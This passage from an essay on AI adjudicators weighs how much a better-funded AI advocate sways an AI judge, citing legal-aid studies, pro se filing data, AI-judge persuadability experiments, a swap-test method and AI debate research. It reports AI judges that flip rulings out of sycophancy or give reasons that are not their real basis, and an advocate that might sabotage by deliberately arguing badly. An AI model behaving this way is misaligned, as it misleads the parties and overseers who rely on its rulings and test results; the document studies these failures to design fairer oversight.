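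All of the defendants had qualified lawyers and faced the same prosecutors and judges. Anderson and Heaton interviewed people who worked in the system and attributed much of the difference to resources. The public defenders worked in teams with investigators. The private lawyers worked alone for low flat fees, which gave them little reason to prepare thoroughly. This is probably the most worrying result for an adjudicator between communities, because guaranteeing each side a competent advocate would not have reduced the difference at all.

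*The Luck of the Draw* (2007), by David Abrams and Albert Yoon, found a smaller but still substantial gap within the public defender's office in Las Vegas, which assigned felony cases to its lawyers at random. A defender with ten years of experience reduced the average length of incarceration by 17% relative to one in the first year. Abrams and Yoon found no significant difference by law school. That is a reason to be wary of judging advocates by their credentials, and perhaps of trying to equalise AI advocates by giving each community a model of the same name.

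### AI and people without lawyers

Since late 2022, people with internet access have been able to ask a chatbot to draft a lawsuit. If lawyers helped mainly by writing good documents, people who represent themselves should now be doing better than before.

People without lawyers are filing more cases. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined more than 4.5 million non-prisoner civil cases in American federal courts from 2005 onwards. The share with a self-represented party stayed near 11% for almost two decades and reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The annual number of these cases rose from an average of about 23,000 before 2023 to 41,490 in 2025, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 by May 2026. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, and it was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, where much of the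 work is writing a clear account of what happened. Self-representation hardly rose in fields such as patents.

The increase was especially large in Vermont's small court, which received about 45 cases a year from people without lawyers before 2022 and more than 1,100 in 2024, according to MIT Technology Review's *How courts are coping with a flood of AI-generated lawsuits* (2026). The article also describes a viral Reddit post from December 2024 that advised immigration applicants suing over delays to draft the petition with Microsoft's Copilot, pay a lawyer $150 to polish it, and file in Vermont, where the court was quick.

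The results have changed much less. Shah and Levy looked at cases that ended within 180 days of filing, so that they could compare recent cases with old ones. Self-represented parties won clear victories in under 1% of them, both before and after the arrival of chatbots. Judges dismissed about 60% before and 63% after. Outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, and settlements rose from about 20% to 23%.

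Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites the last two figures as a sign that self-represented people may be doing better. But the combined rate of dismissals and losses fell only from 79% to 76%. The counts are more favourable, with settlements within 180 days rising from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the people who settled might not otherwise have gone to court.

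MIT Technology Review concluded that people without lawyers are still far more likely to lose than people with them. Shah and Levy rely on earlier research for that comparison, since their own data on outcomes follow self-represented parties over time. *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* (New England Biz Law Update, 2026) also cites the legal analytics company Lex Machina, which found that unrepresented plaintiffs in federal employment cases lose more than forty times for every win when a court decides on the merits. Some of those losses reflect weak cases, because lawyers turn down plaintiffs who are likely to lose.

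Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, linked about 12,000 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs to court records and flagged those whose style resembled AI writing, with sentences of similar length, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots overuse. Among complaints that did not use a standard court form, the flagged ones looked more professional and had about 37% more legal citations per thousand words than the others filed in the same period. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of the unflagged ones, and their cases also tended to end earlier.

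This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse. Flagged complaints came more often from first-time filers, and people with hopeless cases may be more inclined to use a chatbot because no lawyer will represent them. The style test is also imperfect, since it would have flagged some complaints from before ChatGPT. Win rates are almost no help either way, because only 47 flagged cases ended in a clear judgment and the plaintiffs won three of them. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who expected polished drafting to close the gap with represented parties.

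Shah and Levy say they cannot prove that AI caused the surge, and their draft had not yet been peer reviewed when 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* appeared. Georgetown Law points to growing household debt and the retreat of federal agencies that used to bring cases on behalf of the public as other possible causes. It also distrusts the AI detector that Shah and Levy used on a sample of 1,600 complaints. The detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The single flag among the older complaints suggests that false alarms are rare, but the detector could still miss AI text that people had rewritten. AI probably caused a good part of the increase, though not all of it.

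Lawyers have the same tools, which may matter more for Hillside than any of this. A cheap AI advocate improves Hillside's brief, but Harbour's advocate improves too. Shah and Levy counted the entries on each case's docket (the court's running list of filings and orders) in the first 180 days of the case. Entries per case rose by 38% for self-represented parties and by 23% in cases with lawyers on both sides. Shah and Levy warn of an arms race in which both sides write more and judges have more to read without resolving more disputes.

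Joshua Levy says progress has been lacking because a lawsuit is a complex task and "not all of it is just drafting text". Someone also has to find the right court, answer motions on time, obtain documents from the other side and decide whether to accept a settlement offer. A chatbot that writes a good complaint does little to help with the eighteen months of litigation that follow.

### From courtrooms to communities

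That last difficulty may be less serious before an AI adjudicator. If the procedure is entirely written, as in the American Arbitration Association's construction cases, drafting is a much larger part of the work. An AI advocate that stays with a case from start to finish can also handle deadlines and forms reliably. Much of the harm that tenants suffer without a lawyer comes from missing a hearing or not knowing that they have a defence, and even Hillside's modest advocate should prevent that. So the largest effects in the housing trials and the poor record of chatbot-assisted plaintiffs probably both overstate Hillside's disadvantage.

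The Philadelphia result is a better guide, because both groups had lawyers and one group had more resources behind it. But a human lawyer has only so many hours, and Szmer and colleagues measured experience on a logarithmic scale because each further case probably adds less than the one before. Harbour can buy a thousand times as much computing as Hillside, a ratio no law firm could match in hours. Whether the thousandth draft adds anything depends on the adjudicator, and we can't learn that from studies of human judges.

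The advantages Galanter describes in dealing with officials may carry over only in part. An adjudicator that doesn't know who wrote a brief can't favour someone it knows, as the clerk did. But Szmer and colleagues describe a benefit of familiarity, which is that judges come to trust repeat players, who exaggerate less because they will face the same judge again. An adjudicator with no memory of earlier cases would remove that reason for restraint along with the favouritism.

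Playing for rules should work even better for Harbour than it did for the car manufacturers. Courts disagree and judges retire, so what a company learns about one judge has limited use. If a single adjudicator interprets the shared rules for everyone, whatever Harbour learns about persuading it applies to every later case.

Hillside, though, is only partly a one-shotter, because it will live under the interpretation for as long as it belongs to the framework. It therefore has a reason to refuse a generous settlement and insist on a ruling, as a small state before the World Trade Organization might. The one-shotters are the people who want to leave Harbour. A young woman who owes Harbour for her schooling will reasonably prefer having her debt cancelled to setting a good precedent, and if only she can bring the case, Harbour can always buy her off. Hillside can prevent that only if the shared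 rules let communities bring such cases in their own name.

The human evidence makes Harbour's advocacy ratio of four plausible but high. Ratios of three or four come from trials in which one group had full representation and the other had little or none, and some careful trials found no clear effect. The federal government's advantage in the Supreme Court was about 1.7, which includes the effect of choosing better cases. If Harbour's ratio were only 1.7, Hillside's odds of two to one would fall to about 1.2 to one, and it would win 54% of the time instead of a third, though still less often than its better case warrants.

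## Measuring how far an AI adjudicator follows the stronger advocate

A human court hears a case once, with whatever lawyers the parties bring, so researchers have had to rely on legal aid lotteries or the rotation of public defenders to measure how much a lawyer affects the outcome. An AI adjudicator can hear the dispute between Harbour and Hillside two hundred times in an afternoon, with the advocates swapping sides, and it keeps no memory from one hearing to the next. A designer can therefore estimate the advocacy ratio before any community is subject to the adjudicator's rulings.

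### Twenty AI judges and fifteen split appeals

For an experiment of this kind, Suttle and Lillis wanted questions on which competent lawyers disagree, so they chose appeals in which at least one judge had dissented. Five came from the US Courts of Appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Irish Supreme Court. Three paragraphs set out the facts of each case, and two more set out the legal arguments on each side.

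OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. They were chosen because early trials suggested that they differed in persuasiveness. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, under instructions to be as convincing as possible while staying honest. The advocates always saw the facts and the legal question, and half of the time they also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Each advocate attempted each task five times and wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

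Twenty set-ups of AI models served as judges, ranging from large commercial systems to small ones that anyone can download. Most models were used in two set-ups, one with more reasoning and one with less. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the question and one argument for each side, then named the winner. The two arguments were written by different advocates and presented in random order. There were about 24,000 trials, and every judge saw the same prompts. Because each advocate appeared at random on both sides, each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the advocates.

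The persuadability score for a pair of advocates is |m1 − m2| / 2n, where m1 and m2 are the numbers of hearings each advocate won and n is the number of hearings between them. Suppose Harbour's advocate meets Hillside's in 180 hearings, speaks for each community in half of them, and wins 140. The score is (140 − 40) / 360, or about 0.28, which means the stronger advocate's win rate is about 28 percentage points above the 50% expected from an indifferent judge. The score runs from 0, where the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, where one of them always wins. Suttle and Lillis calculate a judge's overall score by averaging over all six pairings of the four advocates.

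Because the formula counts any departure from 50%, luck alone produces a positive score. Each pairing had roughly 100 hearings per judge in each half of the experiment, and a judge that decided 100 hearings by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average. The lowest scores are therefore slightly too high, although significance tests showed that luck alone could not explain them.

### What the stronger advocates won

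All 20 judges were persuadable. Averaged over the pairings, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and more than 90% of the time. The widest gap was usually between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, while Claude and Gemini were about equally persuasive. Three of the four advocates also served as judges, and a model might favour prose like its own, but GPT-4o was consistently the weakest advocate.

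Before the most capable judges, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest advocate beat the weakest in 66% to 79% of hearings, which is odds of roughly two to one up to four to one. Harbour's advocacy ratio of four is at the top of that range. Across all pairings, the stronger advocate won 60% to 63% of the time before these judges, which is odds of between 1.5 and 1.7 to one. That is close to the US federal government's edge in the Supreme Court, though this may be a coincidence.

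These results come from only fifteen cases and a single exchange of short arguments. The advocates had no chance to reply, and experiments with AI debate suggest that replies matter. Suttle and Lillis had no human judges for comparison, so we don't know whether a panel of experienced judges reading the same papers would have followed GPT-5.1 less often. The cases also had no agreed right answers, so the stronger advocates may sometimes have led judges to better rulings.

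The models date mostly from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones. It isn't obvious whether newer models would make an adjudicator more or less likely to follow the stronger advocate. Within the same commercial family, the larger model was usually harder to persuade than the smaller one, which suggests that better models make steadier judges. But they also make better advocates, and only a community that can pay for the newest model gets that benefit.

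### Judges that only look independent

A low score can mean that a judge forms its own view of the case and keeps to it, or that it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one and answers more or less at random. The score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of judge, so Suttle and Lillis added further tests.

When the hearings between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 were repeated with only the order of the parties and arguments reversed, between 11% and 58% of the verdicts changed, depending on the judge. More than a third of the judges consistently favoured one place in the order. Mistral Small 3.2, a small open model, ruled for whichever party came second 65% of the time.

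In another test, the judge first decided each case from the facts alone. It then saw the facts again with an argument by GPT-5.1 for the side it had ruled against, and no argument for the other side. A judge with a firm view of the law should often keep its first ruling.

| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Reversing the order changes the verdict | A one-sided argument changes the verdict |
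|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last two columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 72% | 35% | 75% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 26% | 93% |
| DeepSeek Chat 3.1 | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

Mistral Small and GPT-5.1 have the same figure in the first column, but the other columns show that Mistral's verdicts depended far more on the order of the papers, and that it gave way to three-quarters of the one-sided arguments. A designer who measured only the first column would think them equally good judges. GPT-5-nano had the lowest average persuadability of all 20 judges because it could not recognise good advocates. When the parties changed places, it changed its verdict in 58% of the cases, about as often as if it had chosen at random.

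Suttle and Lillis conclude that order matters for nearly every judge, because reversing the order of the arguments changed more verdicts than the judges' ordinary inconsistency would. They estimated that inconsistency by having each judge decide the cases repeatedly without any arguments. Their conclusion looks too strong for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge least affected by order. It gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two of its runs can disagree in up to 15% of cases (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), and ordinary inconsistency could explain all of the 11% of verdicts that changed. Inconsistency can't explain the 18% that changed for Claude, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so two of its runs should disagree in at most 6% of cases. A better control would have repeated the same prompts with the arguments included, since two opposed arguments may make a case closer and the verdicts less consistent.

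*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work showing that the order of evidence also influences legal professionals, including judges, in criminal cases. This is easier to remedy with an AI adjudicator, which can hear every case in both orders. If the two verdicts differ, either the case is close or it is beyond the adjudicator's ability.

Suttle and Lillis repeated the one-sided test with the judge's own earlier ruling left in the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 55% of trials, up from 11%, while GPT-5.1 went from 17% to 11%. They attribute Claude's behaviour to sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with the user. If the adjudicator let Harbour ask it to reconsider after losing, it might reverse a sound ruling simply because Harbour, writing last, disagreed with it. A fresh copy of the adjudicator should hear any such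 appeal, and Hillside should be able to answer it.

### Better points or better wording

Suttle and Lillis used several methods to separate the effect of new points from that of better wording. They found limited evidence that new points matter.

The researchers showed some advocates the real lawyers' arguments, partly to test whether judges reward good points. If they do, giving everyone the same points should help the weaker advocates catch up. The average gap between advocates shrank for 14 of the 20 judges, but never by a statistically significant amount. The researchers also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy seeing the real arguments. Across four judges, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o gained more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if it had been missing more of the good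 points. However, only one of the eight results was statistically significant on its own, and the eight are not independent, since they involve only two advocates.

The results are discouraging for Hillside, because a list of the best points evidently leaves most of the gap between advocates in place. With DeepSeek Chat as judge, GPT-4o with access to the real arguments beat a copy of itself that had not seen them 68% of the time. When both sides had those arguments, the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in about 90% of hearings before the same judge. The remaining gap may not be only a matter of style. Choosing which point to lead with and answering the obvious objection before anyone raises it lie somewhere between substance and style.

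Suttle and Lillis also compared American and Irish cases. AI models probably contain more information about American law, so American cases should give a skilled advocate more good material. Persuadability was higher in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, although the difference was significant in only 13. This is weak support for the idea, because each country contributed only five cases. The opposite result would also have been just as easy to explain, since a judge with more information about the law should be harder to persuade.

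The Qwen models, open models from China, sided in up to 59% of hearings with the advocate who made more separate points. Gemini 3 Pro, with its smaller reasoning budget, sided 57% of the time with the advocate who made fewer. Across all judges, submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis point out that this may only mean that advocates turn to purpose when the text is against them.

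No advocate in the experiment exploited these preferences. Each wrote without knowing the judge and could not test a draft. With a simulator like the American Arbitration Association's, Harbour could quickly learn whether the adjudicator favors three points or seven. The measured gaps may therefore understate what a well-funded advocate could achieve before a judge it has studied.

Human lawyers may not be able to tell reliably whether the two sides' briefs are evenly matched. Suttle and Lillis gave two law graduates 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written by different models for the same side of the same case, and asked which argument would be more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, where guessing would produce about 90. Both ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did, but neither agreed with the AI judges in ranking GPT-4o last. One of them ranked Gemini last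 by a clear margin.

So the AI judges respond to something that the graduates did not value. It could be a superficial feature of the prose or a real quality that the two recent graduates overlooked. The graduates also disagreed with each other, which is a reason not to treat either one's judgment as the standard. Either way, if Hillside's lawyers think Harbour's brief is no better than their own, their opinion is weak evidence of how the adjudicator will react.

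### When the law gives a clear answer

Other experiments make AI judges look very hard to sway. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, varying how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Earlier researchers had given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges, who were influenced by sympathy. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried without success to prompt it to judge more like the federal judges.

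Their next study, *Silicon Formalism*, reused an experiment that Klerman and Spamann had run with 61 federal judges in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2024). Two people who live in the same state have a car accident in another state, and a court in a third state must decide which law applies. A Wyoming court must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court must use the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which here is where both people live. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 applied the correct law every time and the human judges 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors. Among older models, OpenAI's o4-mini was correct 79% of the time and GPT-4.1 50%, which is no better than guessing between two states.

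Sympathy had no significant effect on GPT-5 or the human judges in this experiment, according to a French account, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*. Apparent resistance to sympathy is therefore not unique to AI, and the judges' sensitivity to it in the war crimes case may depend on the kind of case.

These findings are compatible with those of Suttle and Lillis, who deliberately chose questions that the law leaves open. The car accident has a correct answer, and a sympathetic plaintiff is a fact about a person, not an argument about what the law means. The same model could apply a clear rule perfectly and still follow the better advocate when the rule is unclear. In Harbour and Hillside's dispute, a good model should correctly decide how much each leaver owes, whoever argues, but the stronger advocate could sway its reading of "prevent".

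An adjudicator that resists appeals to sympathy can also be unfair to Hillside if it dismisses the story of the woman who stayed for eleven years as such an appeal and overlooks the evidence in it.

Posner is not sure that following the rules so strictly is a virtue. In an April 2026 lecture, described in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he noted that law students are rigid in the same way and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" An experienced judge may depart from a rule to avoid an unjust result.

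A strict adjudicator also gives a skilled advocate an obvious incentive to make a hard question look easy. Harbour can argue that "prevent" means to make impossible and that nothing is left to interpret. An adjudicator that favours clear rules may readily accept this argument. In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, arguments from the text of the law succeeded, which is consistent with this worry but doesn't establish it.

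### Running a swap test

The swap test measures the advocacy ratio for one dispute, or for a set of them. A designer could run it as follows.

1. Fix the record, so that both advocates work from the same facts, evidence and shared rules. If the aim is to include the value of Harbour's search for evidence, let each advocate gather its own evidence afresh for each community it represents.
2. Have each advocate write briefs for both communities, with a new brief for every hearing.
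3. Remove anything that identifies the author, and put Harbour's case first in half of the hearings and Hillside's first in the other half.
4. Give each hearing to a fresh copy of the adjudicator.
5. Count the stronger advocate's wins separately for each community.
6. Add some hearings in which copies of one advocate argue both sides, as a check on the arithmetic.

The arithmetic assumes that a side's odds of winning equal its merits ratio times its advocacy ratio. Statisticians rate chess players in a similar way. They give each player a strength and take the ratio of two players' strengths as the odds that the first beats the second.

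Suppose that Harbour's advocate argues 90 hearings for each community and wins 80 for Hillside and 60 for Harbour. Its odds of winning are 80 to 10, or 8, for Hillside and 60 to 30, or 2, for Harbour. Because the merits favour Hillside, 8 is the advocacy ratio times the merits ratio, and 2 is the advocacy ratio divided by the merits ratio. Multiplying the two odds cancels the merits and gives the square of the advocacy ratio, which is 16, so the advocacy ratio is 4. Dividing 8 by 2 cancels the advocacy and gives the square of the merits ratio, which is 4, so the merits ratio is 2 in Hillside's favour. These ratios imply that Hillside wins one in three hearings with its own advocate, as it does here with 30 wins in 90.

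Harbour's advocate won 140 of the 180 hearings altogether, which gave the pairwise persuadability of 0.28 in the earlier example. That 78% win rate corresponds to odds of 3.5, slightly below the advocacy ratio of 4. The average win rate understates the advocacy ratio because an advocate's strength changes the win rate less when the merits already strongly favour one side. If Hillside's merits ratio were 20, the same advocate would win 99% of its hearings for Hillside and 17% of those for Harbour. Its average would be only 58%, and the persuadability score would fall to 0.08, even though the advocate would be just as strong.

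Pairwise persuadability measures how much the choice of advocate matters over a particular set of cases, whereas the advocacy ratio measures how strongly the advocate sways the judge and should apply better to cases that are closer or less close than those. Claude Sonnet 4.5, among the best judges in Suttle and Lillis's results, significantly favoured one party in 13 of the 15 cases with either reasoning budget when the advocates had seen only the facts. The odds of between two and four that the strongest advocate achieved before such judges therefore probably understate its advocacy ratio in a close case.

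A designer needs about 194 independent hearings to have a four-in-five chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the stronger advocate wins 60% of the time rather than 50%. A 55% win rate would take nearly 800 hearings to detect, and an 80% win rate only about 20. Estimating the ratios precisely takes more hearings than showing that an advantage exists. With the 180 hearings above, the 95% range runs from about 2.7 to 5.9 for the advocacy ratio and from about 1.3 to 3 for the merits ratio.

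The hearings need to be independent. If the designer reruns the same four briefs two hundred times, the result shows how the adjudicator responds to those briefs, but the next brief from the same advocate may be better or worse. New briefs solve that problem for one dispute. To learn how the adjudicator treats communities in general, the designer also has to spread the hearings over many disputes, and hearings of the same dispute tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1, then 195 hearings spread over 15 disputes provide only about as much information as 89 independent ones. For the same reason, Suttle and Lillis's 24,000 trials are weaker evidence than 24,000 independent trials would be.

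### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that a strong advocate helps either side equally. The results for Harbour and Hillside could also come from an evenly balanced case in which the stronger advocate multiplies Hillside's odds by 8 and Harbour's by only 2, perhaps because Hillside has more good arguments that a weaker advocate would miss. With the stronger advocate, Hillside would still win 80 of 90 and Harbour 60 of 90, so swapping the advocates can't by itself distinguish the two explanations.

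Additional hearings between copies of one advocate can distinguish these possibilities. If the formula holds, Hillside will win two-thirds of them, whether both copies are strong or both are weak. If the case is evenly balanced between weak advocates, Hillside will win half of the hearings between weak copies. If Hillside's win rate differs between strong pairs and weak pairs, the case has no single merits ratio, and the designer has to decide which kind of hearing defines the better case. The strong pair seems the better choice, because it brings more of the relevant points before the adjudicator.

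Sabotage is a more serious danger, because Harbour's advocate has a reason to argue badly for Hillside. Suppose it holds back and wins only 60 of its 90 hearings for Hillside. Both odds are then 2, and the formula gives an advocacy ratio of 2 instead of 4 and a merits ratio of 1 instead of 2. Harbour's advocate looks less dominant, and Hillside's case looks no better than Harbour's. Whoever runs the test should therefore hold a copy of each advocate, with the same model and computing budget, and instruct it independently of the community that owns it. The copy won't include any human team that supports the advocate, so the test won't measure what those people add.

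The merits ratio also includes the adjudicator's own prejudices. If the adjudicator learned mostly from writing by communities like Harbour, it may favour Harbour whoever the advocates are, and the formula will count that bias as part of Harbour's merits. Swapping advocates can't reveal the bias, so a designer also needs cases with known answers, such as the car accident, with the communities' names exchanged and a strong advocate arguing for the wrong answer. An adjudicator that still decides these cases correctly has at least shown that it will apply a clear rule despite a good brief for the other side.

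When the rule is clear enough, the ratio can't be computed. If Hillside wins all 180 hearings, the odds are infinite in one arrangement and zero in the other. The designer learns only that the advocates made no difference the test could detect, which is enough for deciding the case.

Finally, a persuadability ratio goes out of date when Harbour buys a better model or the developer updates the adjudicator, because Suttle and Lillis define persuadability for a particular judge and a particular pair of advocates. This matters most if the adjudicator uses the ratio to correct its verdicts, since an outdated correction could itself be unfair.

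### Why complaints cannot replace testing

Measuring how far an adjudicator follows the stronger advocate costs money, but a designer who waits for complaints instead may miss the problem. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), people with weaker AI agents did worse and mostly failed to notice.

Anthropic set up an office marketplace for 69 of its employees in San Francisco, each with $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then did all the bargaining without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the marketplace in four parallel runs. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants did not know about this difference, or which run would lead to a real exchange of goods. The real exchange followed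 one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed runs, people represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, while the median price was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so they did not make up for having a weaker model.

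Participants then rated each deal's fairness from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic also asked participants to rank their own results from all four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce.

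Anthropic describes Project Deal as a pilot with self-selected participants, and twenty-eight people are too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus. The participants were also colleagues trading things they could do without, and a few dollars on a second-hand bike may not be worth resenting. A community that loses a case about the right to leave will notice, but it will not know whether it lost on the merits or because the other side had a better advocate. Project Deal's participants saw their results with both models before ranking them, whereas Hillside sees one ruling and cannot compare it with the ruling it would have received with the better advocate.

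The adjudicator's written reasons are not enough to establish how far it follows the stronger advocate. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner warned in his lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal reasons that may not be the real basis for their decisions. Suttle and Lillis noticed that their judges occasionally named a winner that the reasoning just before it seemed to reject.

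Because complaints are also a form of advocacy, Harbour's advocate would write more and better complaints than Hillside's, even about hearings Harbour deserved to lose. A designer who tested only the disputes that drew complaints would mostly investigate the grievances of communities with good advocates. It is better to pick disputes for swap tests at random and to include some that the communities settled before a hearing, because Harbour will have settled the ones it expected to lose.

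## Letting the two sides answer each other

In Suttle and Lillis's experiment, each advocate wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Courts rarely work that way. One remedy for Harbour's advantage is to let Hillside read and answer Harbour's brief before the adjudicator rules. This adds little work, and lawyers take its value for granted. AI safety researchers have studied it more closely because they also deal with a judge who may know less than the parties.

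### Why a reply might favour the truth

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge. Both systems see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's win is the other's loss. The human should be able to judge well even when the question is much too hard for him, provided that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can settle whether it holds in a particular setting.

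Their main argument for it is that a judge can settle a large dispute by checking one small part. Suppose that 1,024 people have left Harbour and its advocate says that 900 of them paid the charge without hardship. If Hillside disputes that total, Harbour has to give separate totals for the first 512 files and the last 512, so that the adjudicator doesn't have to read all 1,024. If the overall total is false, at least one of the two new totals must be false too, and Hillside points to it. Harbour splits that half again, and after ten splits the two sides are arguing about one person's file, which the adjudicator reads.

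Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers, and they generalise it with a theorem from complexity theory, the study of what computers can solve with limited resources. A judge who can only make quick checks can verify answers to problems in a class called NP when one party argues alone. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which most theorists believe is far larger.

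They also tried the idea on a toy problem. The judge, a small image classifier, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one dishonest, each claimed a digit and took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The dishonest debater had to name its false digit in advance. When it could change its claim during the game, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. An adjudicator could likewise require Harbour to state at the outset what it thinks "prevent" means.

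The theory assumes that the debaters are roughly equal in strength, which Harbour and Hillside are not. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate relies on this assumption, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that its opponent can't refute. In their setting equality is easy to arrange, since a network can argue against a copy of itself. The honest debater and the liar in the digit game also used the same search program, with the same number of simulated games per move.

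Another difference is that each debater in the original proposal chooses its own answer. Both may choose the same one, so training should push both towards honesty. Harbour's advocate has an assigned position, and can't decide halfway through the hearing that the charge does prevent people from leaving. In disputes between communities, we can only hope that the side with the better case can expose the other side's mistakes.

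### How much a reply has to change

Under the odds formula, Hillside starts with one-to-two odds of winning. If the advocacy ratio stays at 4, the replies have to raise the merits ratio from 2 to 4 to make the odds even.

A reply could raise the merits ratio by exposing weak points in Harbour's case that a single round of briefs leaves hidden. With equally good advocates, Hillside would then win four times for every loss instead of twice. But Harbour's advocate is also better at replying. It will find more wrong with Hillside's brief and answer Hillside's criticisms more cleverly. If replies raise the advocacy ratio by the same factor as the merits ratio, Hillside gains nothing.

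| Effect of the replies | Merits ratio | Advocacy ratio | Hillside wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replies | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Merits ratio doubles | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Both ratios double | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Advocacy ratio doubles | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| Merits ratio doubles, advocacy ratio halves | 4 | 2 | 67% |

Replies can make the adjudicator more accurate without making the hearing any more equal. Even in the favourable second row, Hillside wins only one dispute in two. If it would win four in five with equal advocates, Harbour's advocate still deprives it of three wins in every ten disputes.

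The last row holds only if replies narrow the gap between the advocates. They could do so if Harbour's advantage comes partly from misleading claims that any competent opponent can spot, such as a figure taken out of context. They are less likely to if the advantage comes from better organisation and emphasis, because a reply gives Harbour another chance to use them.

### What experiments have found

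*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which people debated the answers to reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns, which did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. Two studies from 2024 had more mixed results. In *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and debate helped. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also gave judges mathematics, coding and logic questions with nothing hidden, and the gains were smaller or absent.

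*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the earlier gains from debate came from bringing hidden evidence to the judge, and that debate is less help in checking an argument the judge can already see. This is good news for Hillside in one respect, because it has information about the people who want to leave Harbour that appears in no brief, and a reply gives it another chance to put that information on the record.

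Elasky and colleagues tested the harder situation, in which the judge can see everything. One AI model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and no critic responds. They scored the judge out of 100 by averaging how well it identified right answers and how well it identified wrong ones.

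The critic made a large difference in three of the five pairings of models. It raised the judge's score by 15.7 points when Claude Opus 4.6 debated before Opus 4.5, and by 14.0 when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated before Gemini 3 Flash. When Qwen3.5-122B debated before a smaller Qwen model, the score rose by 14.0 points with one prompt and 7.3 with a simpler one. Judges in these pairings became 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to endorse wrong answers, and hardly any more likely to reject right ones. The other two pairings showed no effect.

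Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions, though five pairings is a small sample. For a pairing to succeed, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less for itself once it had a critic's opinion to read.

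Both conditions could fail for Hillside. The communities would presumably choose a very capable model as their adjudicator, and Hillside's cheap advocate may be less capable. If the adjudicator notices everything in Harbour's brief that Hillside's advocate does, the reply adds little apart from facts. If the adjudicator treats the reply as one more opinion, the reply could even make it less careful.

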